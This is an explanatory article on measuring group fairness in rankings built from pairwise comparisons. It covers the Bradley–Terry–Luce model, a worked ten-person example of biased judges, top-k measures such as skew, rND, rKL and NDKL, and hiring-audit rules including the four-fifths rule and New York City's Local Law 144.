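# Group fairness measures for rankings: representation in top positions and accuracy for each group

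## Rankings recovered from comparisons, and two questions to ask about groups

In pairwise comparison, judges look at two candidates at a time and pick the better one, and a statistical procedure turns their choices into a single ranking. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in the 1920s. It remains popular because most people find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to mark either one out of 100. But a judge who favours one group of candidates brings that preference to every pair that mixes the groups, and the procedure passes it on to the final ranking. Group fairness measures are numbers that describe how a particular group fares in that ranking. An auditor chooses one group to check, called the protected group, and everyone else makes up the other group.

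Employers, schools and AI companies all have uses for rankings of this kind. Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe an imagined recruitment platform that shows pairs of CVs to outside experts and ranks all the candidates from the experts' choices, so that companies can hire those at the top. Language models can also make the comparisons. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them as judges of paired résumés in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. In schools, teachers compare two pieces of student work instead of marking each against a rubric, a practice that *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) describes as gaining attention. The method in *Speech-Based Prioritization for Schizophrenia Intervention* (2025) ranks patients by the severity of their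 symptoms, using a model that compares recordings of their speech. Language models are themselves ranked on the website Arena, where users type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains how the votes become scores. Every major AI lab uses the resulting leaderboard, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

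### From choices to scores

Organisers choose people from the population, pair them, and ask judges to pick a winner from each pair. They normally repeat these three steps many times, so the same two people may meet more than once. An analyst then estimates a score for each person from the wins and losses, and sorts people by score. The results form a comparison graph, in which each person is a point and a line joins any two people who have met, weighted by each person's share of the wins between them.

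Sorting directly on the choices, without scores, has two problems. First, most pairs are never compared. Ten people make 45 pairs, but a thousand make 499,500, and few organisers can pay for that many judgements. They may not need to, since *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), which had language models compare research papers for peer review, reports a high-quality ranking from under 2% of the possible pairs. Second, the choices contradict one another. A weaker candidate sometimes wins by luck, and X can beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X, in which case no order agrees with all three results.

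The usual way to get scores from such data is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Each person *i* has a score *s*, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

Someone with a score of 5 beats someone with a score of 4 with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴) = 148.4 / (148.4 + 54.6), or 73%. A two-point lead gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

The analyst looks for the scores that make the observed results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. With two people, if one wins 73 meetings out of 100, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is 0.99. With more people, a computer adjusts all the scores together until the number of wins the model predicts for each person equals the number that person actually had. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026)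 derives this condition. Other recovery algorithms can give different rankings from the same results.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. If everyone's score rises by 10, so that 5 against 4 becomes 15 against 14, the stronger person still wins 73% of the time. However many comparisons we collect, they determine the scores only up to an added constant. By convention, analysts usually choose the constant that makes the scores sum to zero, but any choice gives the same ranking.

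This matters for groups if the organisers only pair women with women and men with men. Each group then has its own free constant, and an analyst could move all the women up or down the scale without changing the probability of any result. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) uses this design as its example of data from which the usual estimate does not exist. For the estimate to exist, there must be some mixed pairs, and each group must have won at least one of them. If no woman ever beat a man, the best-fitting gap between the groups would be infinite. More generally, however the people are split into two sets, someone in each set must have beaten someone in the other, a condition Fang and colleagues trace to a 1957 result.

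### True, perceived and recovered scores

From here on, we use an example with ten people in two groups, A and B, where B is the protected group. Each group has five members, with true scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A5 is the member of A whose score is 5, B2 is the member of B whose score is 2, and so on. The true score is the quality that the ranking should reflect. In practice we usually can't observe it, but in this example it is given.

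Now suppose that judges see every B as 1.5 points worse than they are but see the As correctly. This shift of −1.5 is the group bias, and it depends only on which group a person belongs to. The perceived score is the true score plus the group bias, so it is 3.5 for B5, 2.5 for B4, and so on down to −0.5 for B1. Real bias is surely less uniform, but a constant is the simplest form to reason about, and it is enough to distort the ranking.

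The judges choose based on perceived scores. On true scores, B5 would beat A4 in 73% of meetings, but the judges see B5 as 3.5 and A4 as 4, so B5 wins only 38%. A3 and B3 are equally good, yet A3 wins 82% of the time. Comparisons between two Bs are unaffected because both scores drop by the same amount, so B5 still beats B4 in 73% of meetings. The distortion affects only the mixed pairs, which make up 25 of the 45 pairs.

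The analyst estimates the recovered scores from the choices, and the recovered ranking orders people by those scores. If B5 wins 38 of 100 meetings with A4, the estimated gap is the logarithm of 38/62, or −0.49, so B5 comes out about half a point behind A4 despite truly being a full point ahead. More comparisons would remove the effect of luck but leave this 1.5-point error. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) note in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that, for a fixed set of people, the estimates converge on the underlying scores as long as the comparison graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every line keeps growing, but here the underlying scores are the perceived ones. In the limit, with scores set to sum to zero, the recovered scores in the example run from 2.75 for A5 to −2.75 for B1.

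The same choices would also result if the judges saw the Bs correctly and rated every A 1.5 points too high, or if they made no systematic error and the Bs really were 1.5 points weaker. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases using the comparisons alone. To call the gap a bias, the auditor needs either outside evidence about quality or an assumption, most often the equal-merit assumption that true scores have the same distribution in every group.

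Outside evidence sometimes exists. For a data set called IMDB-WIKI-SbS, crowdworkers looked at pairs of photographed faces and picked the older person, and researchers can check those choices against the people's real ages. The older person won 81.6% of the comparisons, so the crowdworkers made mistakes but did much better than chance. Ahnert and colleagues then kept equal numbers of men and women at each age, and still found that the crowdworkers saw women as younger than men of the same age. The effect was small, much smaller than the bias in the researchers' own simulations. Still, it is a measured gap between true and perceived scores, while most discussions have to assume one.

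### Two places where bias enters

Bias can enter through the judging itself, even without ill will. Ahnert and colleagues give the example of a candidate for a managerial job who comes from a poor family and loses comparisons for lacking the manners that judges expect of a manager. The bias can also favour a group that readers might not expect. When Castleman and colleagues gave language models pairs of equally qualified résumés that differed only in signals of race and gender, some of the models favoured Black candidates and women for software engineering jobs. Evaluations should therefore measure which group loses, and by how much, for each set of judges.

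Some biases in judging are easy to correct within the model. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard of language models built on users' choices between two data analyses, includes a term for users' preference for one position on the screen. This works because the same analysis can appear in either position, so its quality and position vary separately. A person's group, however, does not change from one comparison to the next. Fang and colleagues point out that individual scores absorb the effect of any such fixed characteristic, and the analyst needs an extra constraint to separate the two.

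The other place is the choice of whom to compare. Women may rarely appear in comparisons of job performance in a mostly male field. Students whose parents did not go to college may think a scholarship is not for them and never apply. Items already near the top attract more comparisons because more people see them. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that recovery algorithms can treat a lack of comparisons as a lack of merit, ranking people low because they had little opportunity to compete. How far this happens depends on the algorithm. Under the plain Bradley–Terry–Luce model, having few comparisons makes a person's score less certain but not necessarily lower.

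Choosing which scores to publish can distort a ranking even when every judge is impartial. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and published only the one with the best score. Each score contains some luck, so the best of many tends to be a lucky one. In the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models with private testing could outrank a stronger family with a single submission.

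### Two questions, three rankings

An auditor who has a recovered ranking can ask whether the protected group is fairly represented at the top, and whether the ranking is as accurate for its members as it is for everyone else. To answer the first question, the auditor needs only the order, each person's group, and some idea of a fair share. To answer the second, the auditor also needs the true scores or a substitute for them.

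Inaccuracy is measured in discordant pairs, which are pairs of people whose order in the ranking contradicts their true scores. For example, A4 and B5 are discordant if A4 is ranked above B5. A pair with equal true scores, such as A3 and B3, cannot be discordant, since neither order is wrong. The ten people make 45 pairs, five of which are tied, so a ranking can get at most 40 pairs wrong.

Here are three rankings of the ten, from first place to last.

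| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | A5 | A4 | B5 | A3 | B4 | A2 | B3 | A1 | B2 | B1 |
| Ranking 2 | A5 | B1 | A4 | B2 | A3 | B3 | A2 | B4 | A1 | B5 |
| Ranking 3 | A5 | B5 | A4 | B4 | A3 | B3 | A2 | B2 | A1 | B1 |

Ranking 1 follows the perceived scores. The procedure produces it when the judges are biased and there are so many comparisons that chance no longer affects the result. It has four discordant pairs, and in each one an A is ranked directly above a B who is one point better: A4 above B5, A3 above B4, A2 above B3, and A1 above B2.

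Ranking 3 follows the true scores, with the A placed first in each tie, and has no discordant pairs. Ranking 2, an artificial case, keeps the As in the same places but lists the Bs in reverse, weakest first. Half of the 40 possible pairs are then discordant, the same share that shuffling the ten names would give on average.

Yet in both Ranking 2 and Ranking 3, the As hold the odd-numbered places and the Bs the even-numbered ones, so any measure that uses only group membership and position gives the two rankings the same value. An employer who interviews the first four people would meet A5, B5, A4 and B4 under Ranking 3, but A5, B1, A4 and B2 under Ranking 2. Ranking 2 puts B5, who shares the highest true score of the ten, in last place.

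## Setting the reference: groups, fair shares and true scores

The first four people in Ranking 1 are A5, A4, B5 and A3, so group B, the protected group, has one of the top four places. Whether that is too few depends on the share group B ought to have. This share can't be derived from the ranking, so an auditor has to choose it before calculating anything. The auditor must also decide what to assume about merit, how to tell who belongs to group B, and where to get true scores. Any of these choices can reverse the conclusion about whether the ranking is fair.

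### The target share

The usual target is the group's share of the candidate pool. *hyperFA*IR* (2025) treats a ranking as fair if the protected group's share of the top places stays close to its share of the pool all the way down the ranking. Half of the ten people are Bs, so two of the first four should be Bs, but Ranking 1 has only one. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) lists two other common targets: an equal share for every group regardless of size, and the group's share of the relevant items, which in hiring means the qualified candidates. An auditor can also base the target on a wider population, such as the local workforce, or on a policy quota.

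| Target for group B | Share | Places due in the top four | Ranking 1, with one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten candidates | 50% | 2 | one too few |
| Share of a local workforce that is one-quarter B | 25% | 1 | on target |
| Policy quota | 40% | 1.6, rounded up to 2 | one too few |
| Share of qualified candidates, by true score | 50% | 2 | one too few |
| Share of qualified candidates, by recovered score | 0% | 0 | one too many |

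The last two rows count candidates as qualified if they are within one point of the best. By true score, those are A5, B5, A4 and B4. By recovered score, only A5 and A4 pass, because the judges' bias has put B5 behind A5 by 1.5 points. The target for group B drops to zero, so a ranking biased against Bs looks as if it favours them. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias* (2023) reports the same effect in experiments. Biased scores gave the wrong targets for how much attention each group should receive, so a ranking that met those targets was still unfair.

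Recruiters and job seekers often judge a shortlist by comparing it with the candidate pool. In interviews for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), a recruiter said that a list of 20 with 18 women would be a problem if the pool were split evenly. A job seeker pointed out that a half-male shortlist of nurses would over-represent men. But the pool may reflect unfairness, for instance if some qualified people never apply. As a compromise, the TREC Fair Ranking Track, a research competition in ranking Wikipedia articles, used a target that combines each group's share of the world population with its share of the relevant articles, according to *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026).

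The ranked people may also be only some of the candidates. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between ranking a full population, such as every applicant for a job, and ranking a small subset retrieved from a much larger population, as a search engine does. The group shares in the subset can be very different from those in the population. Suppose a CV filter picked our ten people from 40 applicants, 30 of them Bs, keeping half of the As and only a sixth of the Bs. Ranking 3 has two Bs in its top four, which exactly matches their share of the ten. Measured against the 40 applicants, group B should have three places, and the filter caused the shortfall. An auditor should use the shares among the ten to check the ranking alone, and the shares among the 40 to check the whole hiring process.

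A small pool also limits how unfair a count can look. With only five As, at least three of the first eight people must be Bs, even if the judges put every A first. An auditor who looks only at the top eight could easily miss a severe bias.

### Two assumptions about merit

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, set out the two main assumptions an auditor can make about true scores. They distinguish the qualities a decision should rest on, the measurements of those qualities, and the decisions. In a recovered ranking, these correspond to the true scores, the recovered scores and the order.

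The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that measurement barely changes how far apart people are, so two equally good people get almost equal scores. The second, "we're all equal" or the equal-merit assumption, is that the Wasserstein distance between the groups' true scores is close to zero. This distance is the average amount that scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's.

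In our example, both groups have true scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so that distance is 0 and the equal-merit assumption holds. For the perceived scores, the distance is 1.5. "What you see is what you get" fails, because A5 and B5 are equally good but appear 1.5 points apart. An auditor who sees only the 1.5-point gap can conclude that at least one of the two assumptions is wrong, but not which. Both would be wrong if the groups truly differed and the judges exaggerated the difference.

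If groups are equal in merit, the natural target for each group is its share of the candidate pool, and a shortfall too large to be due to chance is evidence of bias. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a procedure that gives every group the same distribution of outcomes does not discriminate.

Under "what you see is what you get", the recovered scores are treated as the true scores. Ranking 1 then has no discordant pairs, rather than four, and its lack of Bs at the top reflects who the best candidates are. The auditor would instead check that people with similar scores get similar treatment. Even this can't be guaranteed for a shortlist because, as Friedler and colleagues also prove, any rule that sorts people into separate classes, such as "interview" and "reject", must treat some nearly identical people differently.

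The main objection to assuming equal merit is that it can wrong the better group if merit really differs. Suppose the Bs were half a point weaker than the As, and the judges took another point off their scores. The comparisons would look the same as before. An analyst who assumed equal merit would add 1.5 points to every B, and the best B, truly worth 4.5, would tie with A5. Defenders can reply with a second reading of the assumption, also described by Friedler and colleagues, in which the groups may differ today, but only because of things outside people's control, such as the quality of their schools, so the decision should treat the groups as equal. The mathematics is identical, but the true score now means what a person would have achieved with equal opportunities, and current performance is no longer a good check on it.

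The objection to the "what you see is what you get" assumption is that measurements of people are often biased. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability. The assumption is most convincing when someone has tested the measurement separately for each group.

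*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that measures of individual and group fairness both have versions that suit either assumption, and that the conflict some people see between them is really a disagreement over which assumption to make. The choice can also depend on the purpose of the decision. A college that wants to admit the students who have achieved most by age 18 might trust their grades, while one that wants to offset differences in social class would assume equal merit. Our example assumes equal merit, as do Ahnert and colleagues in their simulations. An auditor who rejects that assumption should not use the pool share as proof of bias.

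### Who is in the group

An auditor often does not know who belongs to the protected group. Law or custom may stop an employer from asking, and applicants may not want to say. Some organisations infer group membership instead. US lenders and health insurers, for example, guess people's race from their surnames and where they live.

Even one wrong label matters in a short list. The labels show one B in the top four of Ranking 1, but if one of the ten labels is wrong and the auditor doesn't know which, the true number could be zero, one or two. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) proves that auditors cannot measure fairness from inferred labels without further assumptions, and gives two assumptions under which they can work out the true values.

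Knowing a tool's error rates can help correct its estimate of a group's share. For example, a tool might recognise 80% of Bs and wrongly label 10% of As as Bs at every rank. If it labels 31% of the top 1,000 people as Bs, the true share *x* satisfies 0.8*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.31, which gives 30%. This correction gives the wrong answer if the tool makes more mistakes among highly ranked people.

Wrong labels do more damage when a system uses them to change the ranking. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested an algorithm from LinkedIn that reorders a list until each group's share of the top places matches its share of the whole. In simulations, they gave 1,000 people per group random scores, reordered them using labels of varying accuracy, and repeated this 100 times for each of six population mixes. Before reordering, the group with the least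 attention received, on average, 60% to 91% as much as the group with the most. Reordering with accurate labels narrowed this gap, but reordering with inaccurate labels sometimes made the list less fair than the original.

They then used real lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 horse riders. The people had stated their own gender, and crowdworkers judged their race from photographs. The researchers used these labels to measure fairness, but gave the algorithm labels inferred from names or faces. The study therefore shows how wrong labels undermine attempts to correct a ranking, rather than how they mislead an auditor. For the chess players, one name-based tool labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. Reordering with these labels made the ranking less fair than the original and gave the actual Hispanic men a smaller share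 of the top places. Among the founders, another tool mislabelled three high-scoring Black men, and the algorithm filled the apparent gap by moving two low-scoring Black men to very high ranks. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels for reordering unless the labels are extremely accurate.

Whose group label to use depends on the aim. If the aim is to find bias in judges, the relevant group is the one the judge thinks a candidate belongs to, so Airbnb uses perceived race when it looks for discrimination by hosts. To learn how members of a group are doing, it is better to ask people how they identify.

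With more than two groups, an auditor can compare each group with everyone else or use a measure that handles all the shares together. Intersections of groups need a separate check. For example, the top four in Ranking 3 are A5, B5, A4 and B4. If both As are women and both Bs are men, women and Bs each have half the places, but there are no B women. Ghosh and colleagues note that if every intersection has its proportional share, every larger group does too.

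Results are less reliable for smaller groups. Ferrara shows that in small intersectional groups, standard measures often flag disparities that are only noise. Ghosh and colleagues dropped any intersection that made up less than 1% of a list, which is practical but leaves the smallest groups unexamined.

### Where true scores come from

Occasionally an auditor can check a ranking against an external fact, such as the real ages of people in photographs. For most qualities that employers and schools care about, no such fact exists, and official records can be misleading. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of arrest records, which exaggerate how often members of one group reoffend if police are much more likely to arrest them than others for the same crime. An auditor who treats these records as true scores will judge a ranking accurate when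 it repeats the same bias.

In a simulation, the researcher makes up the true scores and so knows them exactly. Ahnert and colleagues keep these scores from the recovery algorithms and use them only to count the errors. But the results depend on the simulated bias, which may not resemble that of real judges.

The third source is later outcomes. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) points out that merit may become visible only in the future and partly by chance, as when a new employee turns out to perform well. But employers only see the performance of people they hired. If an employer hires the top four in Ranking 1, it will learn how A3 does in the job but not that B4 would have done better. If the managers who assess performance share the judges' bias, their assessments will seem to confirm the ranking.

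### Changing only the group signal

Some tests can reveal bias without true scores. In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes only the signs of group membership in an application and checks whether its rank changes. Suppose B5's CV goes back to the judges with a name typical of group A. The judges now perceive a score of 5 instead of 3.5, and B5 beats A4 in 73% of comparisons instead of 38%.

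In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to run this kind of test on a large scale. A model wrote 100 neutral CVs for each of five jobs, then nine versions of each CV with the same skills and experience but different details of gender, age, origin, home, languages or disability. The team used a typical CV-matching method to rank the CVs by their similarity to the job description.

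The scores hardly changed, with an average shift for each version of between +0.0013 and +0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranks were less stable. They moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places out of 100, and 84% to 92% of a top ten stayed in it. None of the researchers' 90 checks against thresholds failed, but four were borderline. One was the rank movement for the version with an older woman who had a disability. The other three concerned the general quality of the ranking, including that of the neutral CVs, so they are weak evidence of bias.

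The design would miss some biases because the software ranked each version only against other CVs of the same version. If it had lowered every older woman's score by the same amount, no rank would have changed. In our example, ranking the Bs only against one another gives B5, B4, B3, B2, B1 with or without the bias. The score shift would have revealed such a penalty, and it was slightly positive. Every version also changed at least two details at once, so we cannot separate their effects. And because no version contained only an irrelevant change, such as a different hobby, it is unclear how much of the movement was related to identity. The team ran the experiment once, on invented CVs, and presents it as an illustration of the method.

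Other audits show why such controls matter. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) reports that changing a name in a text substantially changed its score in search models, but finds limited evidence that identity specifically caused the change. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) re-examined a report that language models favour minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalise some of them when ranking them side by side. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They could rule out the reported ranking penalty for hiring, but not for lending or medical triage. The models nearly always identified the test when it was obvious, and they rated two candidates as tied when the only difference was race or a hobby. They also favoured whichever candidate was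 listed first, an effect as large as any demographic effect measured. An auditor should therefore vary the order of candidates and disguise the test.

### Testing for group influence after accounting for merit

Sometimes an auditor has only a finished ranking and some facts about each person. CONDOR, a method Ferrara developed with three co-authors for this case, tests whether rank still depends on group among people with the same legitimate qualifications.

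Suppose an exam has measured everyone's true score in Ranking 1. Each B is two or three places below the A with the same exam result, so group helps to predict rank even after we take the exam into account. Real data rarely contain such neat matches, so CONDOR first computes how similar each pair of people is in their qualifications, group and rank. It then uses a flexible form of regression to remove the part of group and rank that the qualifications can predict. Finally, it measures how strongly the remainders are related, on a scale from 0 to 1.

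To test whether the result could be due to chance, CONDOR replaces the real group labels with random ones 1,000 times. The random labels keep the relationship between group and qualifications but have no separate link to rank. If fewer than 5% of the random sets of labels score at least as high as the real labels, the auditor concludes that group affects rank in some way that the qualifications do not explain.

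A second test ignores qualifications. If rank depends on group only in this test, the influence is indirect. For example, the ranking may reward experience, and Bs may have less of it. If the dependence remains after the auditor accounts for experience, Ferrara calls it direct influence.

Ferrara first tested CONDOR on synthetic data, where the weight given to group was known. CONDOR found an influence of group when that weight was above zero and none when it was zero, whereas two of three rival methods gave false positives. The result in one extreme setting is hard to interpret because Ferrara first defines the qualifications as unrelated to group and later says that they contain all the information about it. In two real data sets, Ferrara replaced the protected attribute with random noise, and CONDOR correctly found no influence.

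CONDOR can miss a group's influence on a ranking, though. For COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, Ferrara built rankings that mixed a prediction from qualifications with one from group alone. When the group prediction had less than half the weight, CONDOR reported no influence. Ferrara counts this as correct because the influence was small, although it was not zero. When Ferrara applied the method to five data sets without adding any bias, most protected attributes showed no influence. The exception was race in Adult, a data set of nearly 49,000 people, where CONDOR found a direct influence. The ranking there was the income recorded in the data, so the finding is about who earns more, not about a ranking algorithm.

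The result depends on which qualifications the auditor includes. If a legitimate qualification that differs between groups is left out, its effect will look like direct influence. The method will also count prejudice as merit if the auditor includes a biased qualification, such as a reference from a prejudiced manager. The score has no sign, so the auditor still has to look at the ranking to see which group is disadvantaged.

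## Counting the protected group in the top positions

An employer who interviews the first five people in Ranking 1 will meet A5, A4, B5, A3 and B4, two of whom are Bs. The simplest fairness measures compare a count like this with the target, which here is half the places. They require a cut-off *k*, the number of places treated as the top.

### Share, ratio and skew

The top-k share is the fraction of the first *k* people who belong to the protected group. For the first five places of Ranking 1, it is 2/5, or 0.4, and the target is 0.5.

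The selection-rate ratio divides the selection rate of the Bs by that of the As, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. Two of the five Bs get an interview, a rate of 40%, and so do three of the five As, a rate of 60%, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If we count all 40 applicants from the CV filter example, two of 30 Bs and three of ten As get an interview, and the ratio falls to 0.22.

Skew is the natural logarithm of the observed share divided by the target share:

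$$\text{Skew}_B@k = \ln\left(\frac{\text{top-}k\text{ share of B}}{\text{target share of B}}\right)$$

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) introduced skew in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* for LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. At *k* = 5, the skew for group B is ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. A skew of zero means the group has its target share, and a negative skew means it has less. Because of the logarithm, half the target share (−0.69) and twice the target share (+0.69) are equally far from zero. The paper's worked example gives −0.3 for half the target share, which is the base-10 logarithm, so skews from different sources are directly comparable only if they use the same base.

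Skew is undefined when a group has nobody in the top *k*, because zero has no logarithm. An auditor can add a small constant to avoid this, but the size of the constant then determines how bad the result looks, and it is simpler to report the group's share of the top *k*.

Each group has its own skew. Group A, with three of the first five places, has a skew of +0.18. When there are many groups, Geyik and colleagues report the lowest skew, MinSkew, and the highest, MaxSkew. MinSkew is never above zero, because one group can exceed its target only if another falls short.

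### How the cut-off changes the verdict

The table gives all three measures for group B at every cut-off in Ranking 1, and the ratio for Ranking 3, which follows the true scores.

| First *k* places | Bs in Ranking 1 | Top-k share | Ratio | Skew | Ratio in Ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.41 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.69 | 1 |
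| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.22 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.41 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.60 | −0.29 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.12 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In Ranking 1 the ratio is 0.33 for the first four places, 0.67 for the first five and 0.50 for the first six. Someone who wanted the ranking to look fair could choose five after seeing the results. The auditor should therefore fix *k* in advance, based on the decision the ranking will inform, such as the number of interviews. Geyik and colleagues suggest 25 for a search engine that shows 25 results on its first page.

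The two rankings have the same number of Bs at every odd cut-off, so the bias shows only at even ones. Five places can't be split evenly, and the extra one goes to an A in both rankings. The biased judges therefore produce a ratio of 0.67 for the first five, but so would perfect judges if ties went to the As.

Geyik and colleagues deal with this by requiring each group to have at least its target share of the places at every cut-off, rounded down to a whole number. Group B should therefore have at least one of the first two or three places, at least two of the first four or five, and so on. Ranking 3 meets this requirement at every cut-off, while Ranking 1 has one B too few in the first two, four, six and eight places.

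### Adding up several cut-offs

Instead of choosing one cut-off, an auditor can combine several and give the early ones more weight. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed three measures that do so. The first, normalized discounted difference or rND, is

$$\text{rND} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\log_2 i}\left|\frac{n_i}{i}-\frac{n}{N}\right|$$

where *i* runs over the cut-offs, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of protected people in the first *i* places, and *n* is their number in the whole list of *N*. *Z* is the largest value the sum could have for a list and group of that size. A score of 0 is therefore perfectly fair and 1 is as unfair as possible.

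Yang and Stoyanovich use cut-offs of 10, 20, 30 and so on. Our list has only ten people, and at a cut-off of 10 every group always has exactly its own share, so we use 5 and 10 instead. At 5, the gap is |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.1 and the weight is 1/log₂5 = 0.43, which gives 0.043. At 10, the gap is zero. In the worst case, there are no Bs in the first five, so the gap at 5 is 0.5, which gives 0.215. rND is therefore 0.043/0.215, or 0.2.

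If three of the first five were Bs, the gap would be |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.1, and rND would again be 0.2. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so gaps of the same size give the same score whether the ranking favours the Bs or the As. Schumacher and colleagues, who reverse the scale so that 1 is fair, point out that all three of Yang and Stoyanovich's measures have this limitation. An auditor who reports one of them should also report the top-k share.

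The second measure, rKL, replaces the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. For the first five places, the divergence is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.020. Dividing by the worst case, ln 2 or 0.693, gives an rKL of 0.03. Small gaps count for less in rKL than in rND because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a threshold chosen for one measure will not suit the other. rKL has the advantage of handling three or more groups without modification.

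The third, rRD, compares the number of Bs for each A in the top places with the same ratio in the whole list. In the first five it is 2/3 against 1, a gap of 0.33. With no Bs, the gap would be 1, so if we treat that as the worst case and divide by it, rRD is 0.33. But with four Bs and one A, the gap would be 3. With five Bs, there would be no As to divide by, and the definition sets the ratio to 0, so a top five of all Bs gets the same score as one with none. Yang and Stoyanovich accept rRD only when the protected group is at most half the population and the ranking does not favour it.

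All of these measures still depend on the choice of cut-offs. With cut-offs at 5 and 10, rND is 0.2 for both Ranking 1 and Ranking 3, but with cut-offs at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, it is 0.79 for Ranking 1 and 0 for Ranking 3. Most of the 0.79 comes from the first two places, which both go to As and carry the most weight.

Geyik and colleagues avoid choosing a single cut-off by using every position. Their measure, NDKL, is a weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each position. Ranking 1 has an NDKL of 0.28 and Ranking 3 has 0.16. Ranking 3 cannot reach zero because the first place holds one person from one group, which alone contributes 0.15. The right comparison for an NDKL is therefore the lowest value possible for the list.

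Yang and Stoyanovich ranked nearly 7,000 criminal defendants by their predicted risk of reoffending. With Black defendants as the protected group, rND was 0.44 and rKL was 0.17. When they ranked the same people by number of prior arrests, rND was 0.23 and rKL was only 0.04, so the two measures suggest quite different levels of unfairness for that ranking. Neither measure shows whether Black defendants were near the top or the bottom, which matters a lot here because a position near the top is unfavorable.

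### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have used the selection-rate ratio since 1978, when four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which is harm to a group from a hiring practice, whether or not anyone intended it. In Ranking 1, the ratio is 0.67 for the first five people and doesn't reach 0.8 until the employer selects nine of the ten.

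An employer with a low ratio can still legally defend the practice by showing that it relates to the job. In a small pool, one placement can change the ratio sharply. If one more B and one fewer A had made the top five, the ratio would have risen from 0.67 to 1.5, so an auditor has to check separately whether chance could explain the shortfall.

New York City applied the same ratio to software with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless it has had a bias audit in the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, 2023). The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, by dividing the category's selection rate by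 the highest rate among the categories.

Many tools give scores and leave the selection to people. For these tools, the auditor uses a scoring rate, which is the fraction of a category that scores above the median of everyone in the data. In Ranking 1, the first five people are above the median, so group B has an impact ratio of 0.67. On the true scores, A3 and B3 are both exactly at the median, so neither counts as above it. Two people from each group are above it, so the ratio is 1.

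National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* describes an earlier draft of the rule that used average scores instead. That would not have worked for rankings recovered from comparisons, because adding the same number to every score changes the ratio of the averages but not the ranking. With scores that sum to zero, the As in our example average 0.75 and the Bs −0.75, a ratio of −1. If the analyst adds 10 to every score, the ratio becomes 9.25/10.75, or 0.86, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Counting people above the median gives the same result with either set of scores.

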